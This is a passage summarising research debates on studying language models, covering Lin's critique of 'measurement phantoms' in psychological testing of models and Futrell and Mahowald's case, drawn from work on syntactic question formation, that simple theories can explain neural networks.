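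The criticism that the field only collects effects applies better to other work, such as the studies Lin describes that give language models human tests of personality, moral reasoning or anxiety without first checking what the scores mean. Some models agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Lin uses the term "measurement phantoms" for the resulting patterns, which are statistical regularities that researchers mistake for psychological phenomena. Lin recommends developing versions of the concepts that suit language models.

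Futrell and Mahowald disagree with AI researchers who doubt that any theory simple enough for people to understand could explain systems as large as language models. In one of their examples, researchers traced a failure to a particular assumption. To turn "the dog that can swim does bark" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front, although "can" comes first in the sentence. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues found that neural networks trained on these questions learned to move the first verb of this kind instead of the correct one. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues kept the same training data but used a more realistic training objective, and the models learned the correct rule. The earlier failure therefore depended on the training objective and did not show that networks cannot learn sentence structure from text alone.
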